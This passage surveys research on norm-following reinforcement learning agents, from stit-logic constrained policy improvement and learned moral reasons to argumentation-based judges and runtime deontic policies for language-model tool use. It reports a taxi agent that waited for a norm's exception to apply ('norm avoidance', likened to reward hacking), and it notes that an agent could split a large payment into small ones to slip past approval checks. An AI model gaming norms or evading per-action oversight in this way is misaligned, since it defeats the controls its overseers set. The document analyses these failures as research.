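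Whoever decides would find it hard to judge "b = 10" directly. It would be more practical to use the recalculated trials to list the policies that win at different values of b and compare how often each breaks each norm. The list would be incomplete because the search concentrated on penalties that do well at b = 10, but people could choose between 35 more ghosts and three more missed deadlines without understanding exponents.

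## Obligations computed from expected utility or learned as reasons

Nearly all the systems so far obey norms that a designer wrote out in full. Researchers have recently tried instead to derive an agent's duties from the value of the actions open to it, or to have the agent learn them from people who correct its mistakes. One project lets several parties argue about when a norm applies.

### Seeing to it that something happens

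Stit logics ("stit" is short for "sees to it that") describe what an agent brings about, as opposed to what happens to it. In these logics, time is a tree. Each branching point is a moment at which the agent can act, and each complete path through the tree is a history, one way the world could go. An action is the set of histories that remain possible once the agent has taken it, and the agent sees to it that p if p is true on all of them. For example, a merchant can see to it that no bandits attack it in the forest by staying at home, but not by entering the forest and happening to meet nobody, because entering leaves open histories with an attack.

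The philosopher John Horty derived obligations from such trees by giving each history a value. An agent ought to see to it that p if p results from all of its best actions. This resembles Hansson's ranking of worlds, but ranks the actions available to the agent instead. Expected act utilitarianism adapts the idea to uncertain environments by defining the best action as the one with the highest expected value. The medicine cabinet example comes from earlier work on this logic.

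Makarova and Abbas (2025), in *Deontically Constrained Policy Improvement in Reinforcement Learning Agents*, combine it with probabilistic computation tree logic. Unlike a formula of linear temporal logic, a formula of this logic can describe all the runs that a policy might produce, together with their probabilities. For example,

P≥0.8(¬danger until market)

means that the merchant has at least an 80% chance of reaching the market without entering a dangerous area first.

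Suppose the merchant has three ways to leave home, with these invented values:

| Action | Chance of reaching the market without danger | Expected points |
|---|---|---|
| Road | 1 | 60 |
| Path | 0.9 | 80 |
| Forest | 0.5 | 120 |

If points are the only thing of value, the forest is the best choice. The merchant then ought to ensure at least a 50% chance of arriving safely, but it has no duty to make this chance 80%. Duties computed from the same points that the agent maximizes can never restrain it, because the best policy already fulfils them all.

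### Improving a policy under a constraint

Makarova and Abbas therefore keep the agent's task separate from its norms. Their example is a home care robot that has to remind someone to take medication, help with a shower and make breakfast. The quickest order may conflict with the expectation that breakfast comes after the shower. The reward covers speed, while a formula covers the norm. The algorithm then looks for the most rewarding policy that satisfies the formula:

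1. It starts with any policy that satisfies the formula.
2. For each state, it calculates the probability of satisfying the formula under the present policy.
3. For each action in a state, it calculates this probability on the assumption that the agent takes the action once and then follows the present policy. It discards actions that fall below the threshold.
4. It switches to the remaining action with the highest expected utility if this is an improvement.
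5. It repeats steps 2 to 4 until nothing changes.

If the merchant starts with the road, the algorithm discards the forest because 0.5 is below 0.8. It then switches to the path, which is worth 20 points more than the road, and stops.

With a threshold, the self-driving car can leave its garage, because a rule that caps the risk of a collision at one in 100,000 permits every route within that limit. Somebody has to choose the cap, but Makarova and Abbas reply that engineers often derive such figures from component failure rates and a wider safety case.

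The algorithm provably ends with a policy that satisfies the formula and that no single permitted change of action can improve, but this is only a local optimum. In a test world with six states, the starting policy was worth 14.64 and the best compliant policy 78.71, although the two differ in just one state. The algorithm first changed the action in a different state, never made the right change, and stopped at a policy worth 26.03. Occasional random choices among the permitted actions helped. But when the norm required a probability of at least 0.85 of reaching a goal without entering a hazard, the algorithm still found the best policy in at most 42 of 100 runs.

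The proof also has a gap, because step 3 assumes that the agent will return to its old policy after the new action. Suppose every step at home earns 10 points. With γ = 0.9, staying there forever is worth 10/(1 − 0.9) = 100 points, more than the path. A merchant that stays for one step and then takes the path still has a 90% chance of arriving safely, so "stay" passes the test and the algorithm adopts it. But a policy repeats its action whenever the state recurs, so the merchant never leaves home and its chance of reaching the market is zero. Checking the whole changed policy before accepting it would close the gap. Makarova and Abbas report no such failure in their tests.

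The algorithm as published needs the transition probabilities as input, as does Kasenberg and Scheutz's planner. *What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent* objects that storing all the transitions of a realistic environment would take too much memory.

### The missing utility

In this logic, obligations are supposed to come from utilities, but the merchant's norm was given as a ready-made formula. Makarova and Abbas explain the norm by positing a second, implicit reward. On their account, satisfying the norm means acting optimally for this "deontic" reward, and the agent maximizes its points among the policies that do so. That would be a lexicographic ordering in which the norm takes priority over points.

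Nobody specifies the deontic reward, and it is doubtful that a suitable one exists. Suppose it is 1 for a safe arrival and 0 otherwise. Its expected value is then 1 for the road and 0.9 for the path, so only the road is optimal. By this definition, a merchant that takes the path fails in its duty, even though the path meets the threshold of 0.8. Changing the reward values does not help. As long as the reward depends only on whether the merchant arrives safely, its expected value is linear in the probability of safe arrival, so it cannot be equal for 0.9 and 1 and lower for 0.5.

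One could value whole histories instead of assigning step-by-step rewards, but Makarova and Abbas note that this is circular. Deciding which histories are best requires a criterion, and the obvious one is a logical statement of the norm. They admit that this seems to make the deontic utility unnecessary, contrary to the basic premise of stit logics that obligations derive from utilities.

The norm constrains the merchant, but only because someone wrote it down. The main theorem doesn't use the logic of agency, and the algorithm would work just as well with a formula taken from a statute. Deriving obligations from the best actions is more useful for finding out what an agent trained on a given reward is in effect committed to than for constraining it.

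Makarova and Abbas explicitly do not yet address norm conflicts. If two formulas contradict each other, no policy satisfies both, so the algorithm has no policy to start from. They do not treat contrary-to-duty obligations either. Once the merchant is among the bandits, "¬danger until market" can no longer come true, and in such states the algorithm permits every action, so the merchant would choose by points alone and fight. The underlying logic could do better, because it recalculates obligations from the actions still available. With a utility that ranked unloading above fighting, the merchant would acquire a duty to unload, but nobody has supplied that utility.

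### Reasons learned from a judge

Dargasz (2025), in *Integrating Reason-Based Moral Decision-Making in the Reinforcement Learning Architecture*, objects to deriving duties from rewards at all, because this tends to commit the agent to judging actions purely by their consequences. Her agent instead uses reasons, which are morally relevant facts that support an obligation. Following Horty's later work, she represents each reason as a default rule, similar to the defeasible rules that a designer wrote for the Pac-Man supervisor, but her agent learns its rules from feedback.

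The test environment consists of two shores and a narrow bridge. A robot has to deliver a package from one side to the other. People walk about and sometimes fall into the water, where they drown unless the robot rescues them in time. The robot can also knock someone off the bridge by colliding with them. Whenever it neglects a reason, a "moral judge" tells it so. The lessons could go like this:

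| Facts | What the robot does | What the judge objects to | Change to the rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Someone is in the water | delivers the package | it had a reason to rescue them | add: in the water ⇒ rescue |
| Someone is on the bridge | pushes past | it had a reason not to push | add: on the bridge ⇒ do not push |
| Both | waits for the bridge to clear | rescue was more urgent | rank the rescue rule higher |

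The robot has no single "rescue" action, just as Pac-Man had no "eat". Dargasz identifies obligations with sequences of primitive actions, so the duty to rescue is the series of moves that bring the robot to the person and get them out. A filter that checks one move at a time cannot enforce such a duty, because almost any single move is compatible with a later rescue. Dargasz therefore treats the ban on pushing as a constraint, which a shield can enforce by removing moves, and the rescue as a task, for which she trains a neural network. The reasoning module determines whether the shield or the network is in control.

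In the initial tests, the prototype learned its rules from feedback and followed the obligations it inferred. Dargasz also tested it in environments with chance events and a larger state space, and compared it with a multi-objective agent trained on separate moral and practical rewards. She calls the results promising but reports limitations in the architecture and the implementation.

An advantage of the design is that an observer can read what the agent has learned. If the agent pushes someone, the observer can check whether it lacked a rule against pushing or ranked that rule too low. Learned penalties don't allow this kind of check. The rules should also carry over to any situation with the same morally relevant facts.

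It is less clear whether the agent can do without an agreed moral theory, as Dargasz hopes. The judge represents a group of stakeholders, but in the experiments it is a program that applies norms someone had already written down. The agent recovered those norms from the program's verdicts, much as the 2018 Pac-Man agent recovered a penalty from recorded games. With human judges, the difficulty would be disagreement. For example, Dargasz suggests that a robot that pushes one person off the bridge to save another is arguably reasoning soundly, but many people would dispute this.

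A fixed priority also takes no account of how likely the rescue is to succeed. If rescuing always outranks not pushing, the robot will push someone into the river for even a slim chance of reaching the person already in it. Dargasz discusses this neglect of consequences and their probabilities, and suggests that future work could rank reasons by expected outcomes. Utility would then be used again, but only to settle conflicts between reasons.

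In the bridge scenario, the robot has a duty to repair a wrong without any special rule for it. When the robot pushes someone into the water, that person is in danger of drowning, so the ordinary rescue rule applies. The robot would then do the right thing, but the rule takes no account of who caused the emergency. This would not work for the gentle murder, where the secondary duty concerns the wrongful act itself rather than an emergency that follows from it. That duty would need a rule that applies when the violation occurs, and neither of the bridge rules has that condition.

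*Moral Rebel Agents* (2026) compares duties and utilities in a similar setting, where agents with an assigned task can also rescue people they come across. A norm forbids the agents to enter hazardous areas. The utilitarian agent broke this norm most often, because it would cross hazards to reach victims. The three agents with a deontic constraint never broke it, and one of them, which also considered utility, rescued more people than the utilitarian agent.

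The agent with only the constraint also completed more of its assigned tasks than an "amoral" agent that pursued only those tasks, 81.3% against 72.6%. Hazardous areas slowed the agents down in that test, so the amoral agent's routes were shorter but took longer. The result doesn't show that obeying norms improves performance in general, because this norm happened to coincide with good navigation, unlike a ban on eating valuable ghosts.

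### Letting the parties argue

In *What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent*, Benoît Alcaraz starts from the fact that the people affected by an agent often disagree about exceptions. A taxi company may think that its cars should be free to stop on the road, while the police may think so only where there is nowhere to park. His pipeline does not require them to agree on one norm base. It has four stages:

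1. The user supplies the norms.
2. An algorithm called ARIA searches records of behaviour for the circumstances in which a norm does not apply.
3. During training, a model of each party, called an avatar, puts forward its arguments about the agent's latest action, and a judge decides which norms the agent has violated.
4. The agent learns to avoid violations first and to earn points second, as in Neufeld's norm-guided reinforcement learning.

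The judge uses abstract argumentation, which the computer scientist Phan Minh Dung introduced in 1995. Whether an argument is accepted depends only on which arguments attack which others, not on what they are about. An argument is accepted if it has no attackers or if all its attackers have been rejected, and it is rejected if an accepted argument attacks it. The norm is one of the arguments. For the ban on stopping on the road, "this is a taxi" attacks the norm, while "the taxi is off duty" and "there is parking nearby" attack "this is a taxi".

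| The stopped taxi is | Accepted arguments | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| on duty, with no parking nearby | this is a taxi | no violation |
| on duty, next to a half-empty car park | there is parking nearby; the ban | violation |
| off duty, with no parking nearby | the taxi is off duty; the ban | violation |

If two arguments attack each other, a ranking of the parties decides between them. Defeasible deontic logic could reproduce these verdicts, but someone would first have to merge the parties' views into one set of rules. The graphs show the disagreement but still require a final authority, because whoever ranks the police above the taxi company settles the hardest cases.

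The avatars can be disconnected after training, which protects any confidential information in them. An investigator could reconnect them after an accident to see which norms applied. Working out the accepted arguments takes about 6 milliseconds for a graph with 2,000 arguments.

Alcaraz tested the judge and the learner with a taxi on a 10-by-10 grid. The taxi must not drive on the pavement, speed, or stop on the road, though the last two bans have exceptions. It earns 100 points for bringing a passenger to a building and loses points as time passes. After two million training steps, which took about ten minutes, it scored 77 out of a possible 79 without violating a norm. It also coped when a simulated operator occasionally insisted on the speed limit despite an exception.

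These tests used a handful of arguments written for the purpose. Alcaraz tested ARIA separately, on standard classification data sets, so the experiments do not show how well the taxi would behave with exceptions that it had extracted from data. ARIA also finds only the exceptions, so someone still has to identify the norms.

### Waiting for an exception

In the most interesting result, which was unplanned, the trained taxi waited for evening before picking anyone up. In this version of the game, passing time carries no penalty until the taxi has a passenger, and a taxi carrying a passenger in the evening counts as late and may speed. The trained taxi broke no norm and reached the highest possible score of 140.5. Judging by the game's scoring, waiting gained it about 4.5 points.

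Alcaraz calls this norm avoidance and compares it to reward hacking, in which an agent collects reward in a way its designers did not intend. The merchant could likewise avoid a norm by felling every tree before picking up its one permitted piece of wood. Alcaraz thinks it is unrealistic to expect people to draft exceptions carefully enough to prevent this, since conceptual flaws have often gone unnoticed in the history of computing. He proposes ways to make the learner less inclined to avoid norms. Avoidance is hard to distinguish from legitimate planning, however. A driver who waits until a parking restriction ends at six o'clock is also waiting for a norm to stop applying, and nobody would object.

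Alcaraz also softens the strict priority for norms with a margin δ, much like the tolerance in Schiehl's method. Any action whose expected violations are within δ of the best stays in the running on points:

| Action | Expected violations | Expected points |
|---|---|---|
| a | 0 | 10 |
| b | 1 | 20 |
| c | 0.2 | 15 |

With δ = 0 the agent picks a, but with δ = 0.3 it keeps both a and c, and picks c. In another test, a taxi with a margin of 1 cut across the pavement once and earned more than the strict taxi. But the margin applies to each decision separately, regardless of earlier violations, so a margin of 1 doesn't limit the taxi to one violation per journey. If speeding saves time at each of ten steps, the taxi may speed ten times.

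None of the taxi's norms is activated by a violation, so the experiments do not test contrary-to-duty obligations. The design could probably represent simple ones, because a violation can be among the facts that activate another norm, and the judge adds up the violations of all norms, as Schiehl's reward does. Both count every norm equally, so Alcaraz suggests adding weights, or using a separate signal for each norm together with a ranking.

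### Deontic policies for language-model agents

Software agents built on language models call tools, move data and send messages to other agents. Joshi, Finin and colleagues (2026), in *Deontic Policies for Runtime Governance of Agentic AI Systems*, apply an explicit norm base to them. Their system, AgenticRei, sits between the model and its tools, much as the normative supervisor sits between Pac-Man's policy and the game:

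1. It intercepts each tool call or message and reduces it to three items: who is acting, what the action is, and what it affects.
2. A logic engine outside the language model looks for permissions and prohibitions that match. If a permission and a prohibition conflict, an explicit priority between the two rules decides. If no rule matches, the system refuses the action.
3. A permitted action goes ahead, and the system adds any resulting duty to the text that the model receives. For a forbidden action, the model receives a refusal instead.

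For example, an agent may install software on a company machine, but must then notify the head of security. A *dispensation* waives such a duty in certain cases. A bank, for instance, need not report a large cash transaction by an exempt customer. The engine can also reason about how things are classified, so a ban on reading protected health information automatically covers a genetic test result if someone has classified such results as health information.

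Joshi and colleagues argue that the policy languages companies now use can permit or deny an action but have no natural way to express duties that follow from it. Their prototype took less than 10 milliseconds per decision, which is fast enough to be practical. They report no test of how a language model behaves under these policies, so their results don't show whether agents carry out the duties they are told about. The connection to commercial agent software is still in progress.

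Writing the policies is also harder than it looks. One example policy forbids a payments agent from making high-value payments without treasury approval. As printed, it has no rule permitting ordinary payments, so the system would refuse those too unless another policy permitted them.

Duties in AgenticRei arise from permitted actions rather than from breaches. A forbidden tool call never runs, so the agent never has to make up for violating a prohibition within the system's reach. Duties can still go unfulfilled, because the system cannot force the model to send a notification. It records a deadline and raises an alarm if the deadline passes, leaving other software or people to respond. The published examples include no rule for what the agent should do once it is late.

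Joshi and colleagues also check actions one at a time and contrast this with methods that verify a whole sequence. Checking single actions keeps decisions fast and predictable, but it permits the kind of avoidance the taxi learned. If small payments are allowed and large ones need approval, an agent could split a large payment into small ones that each pass the check.
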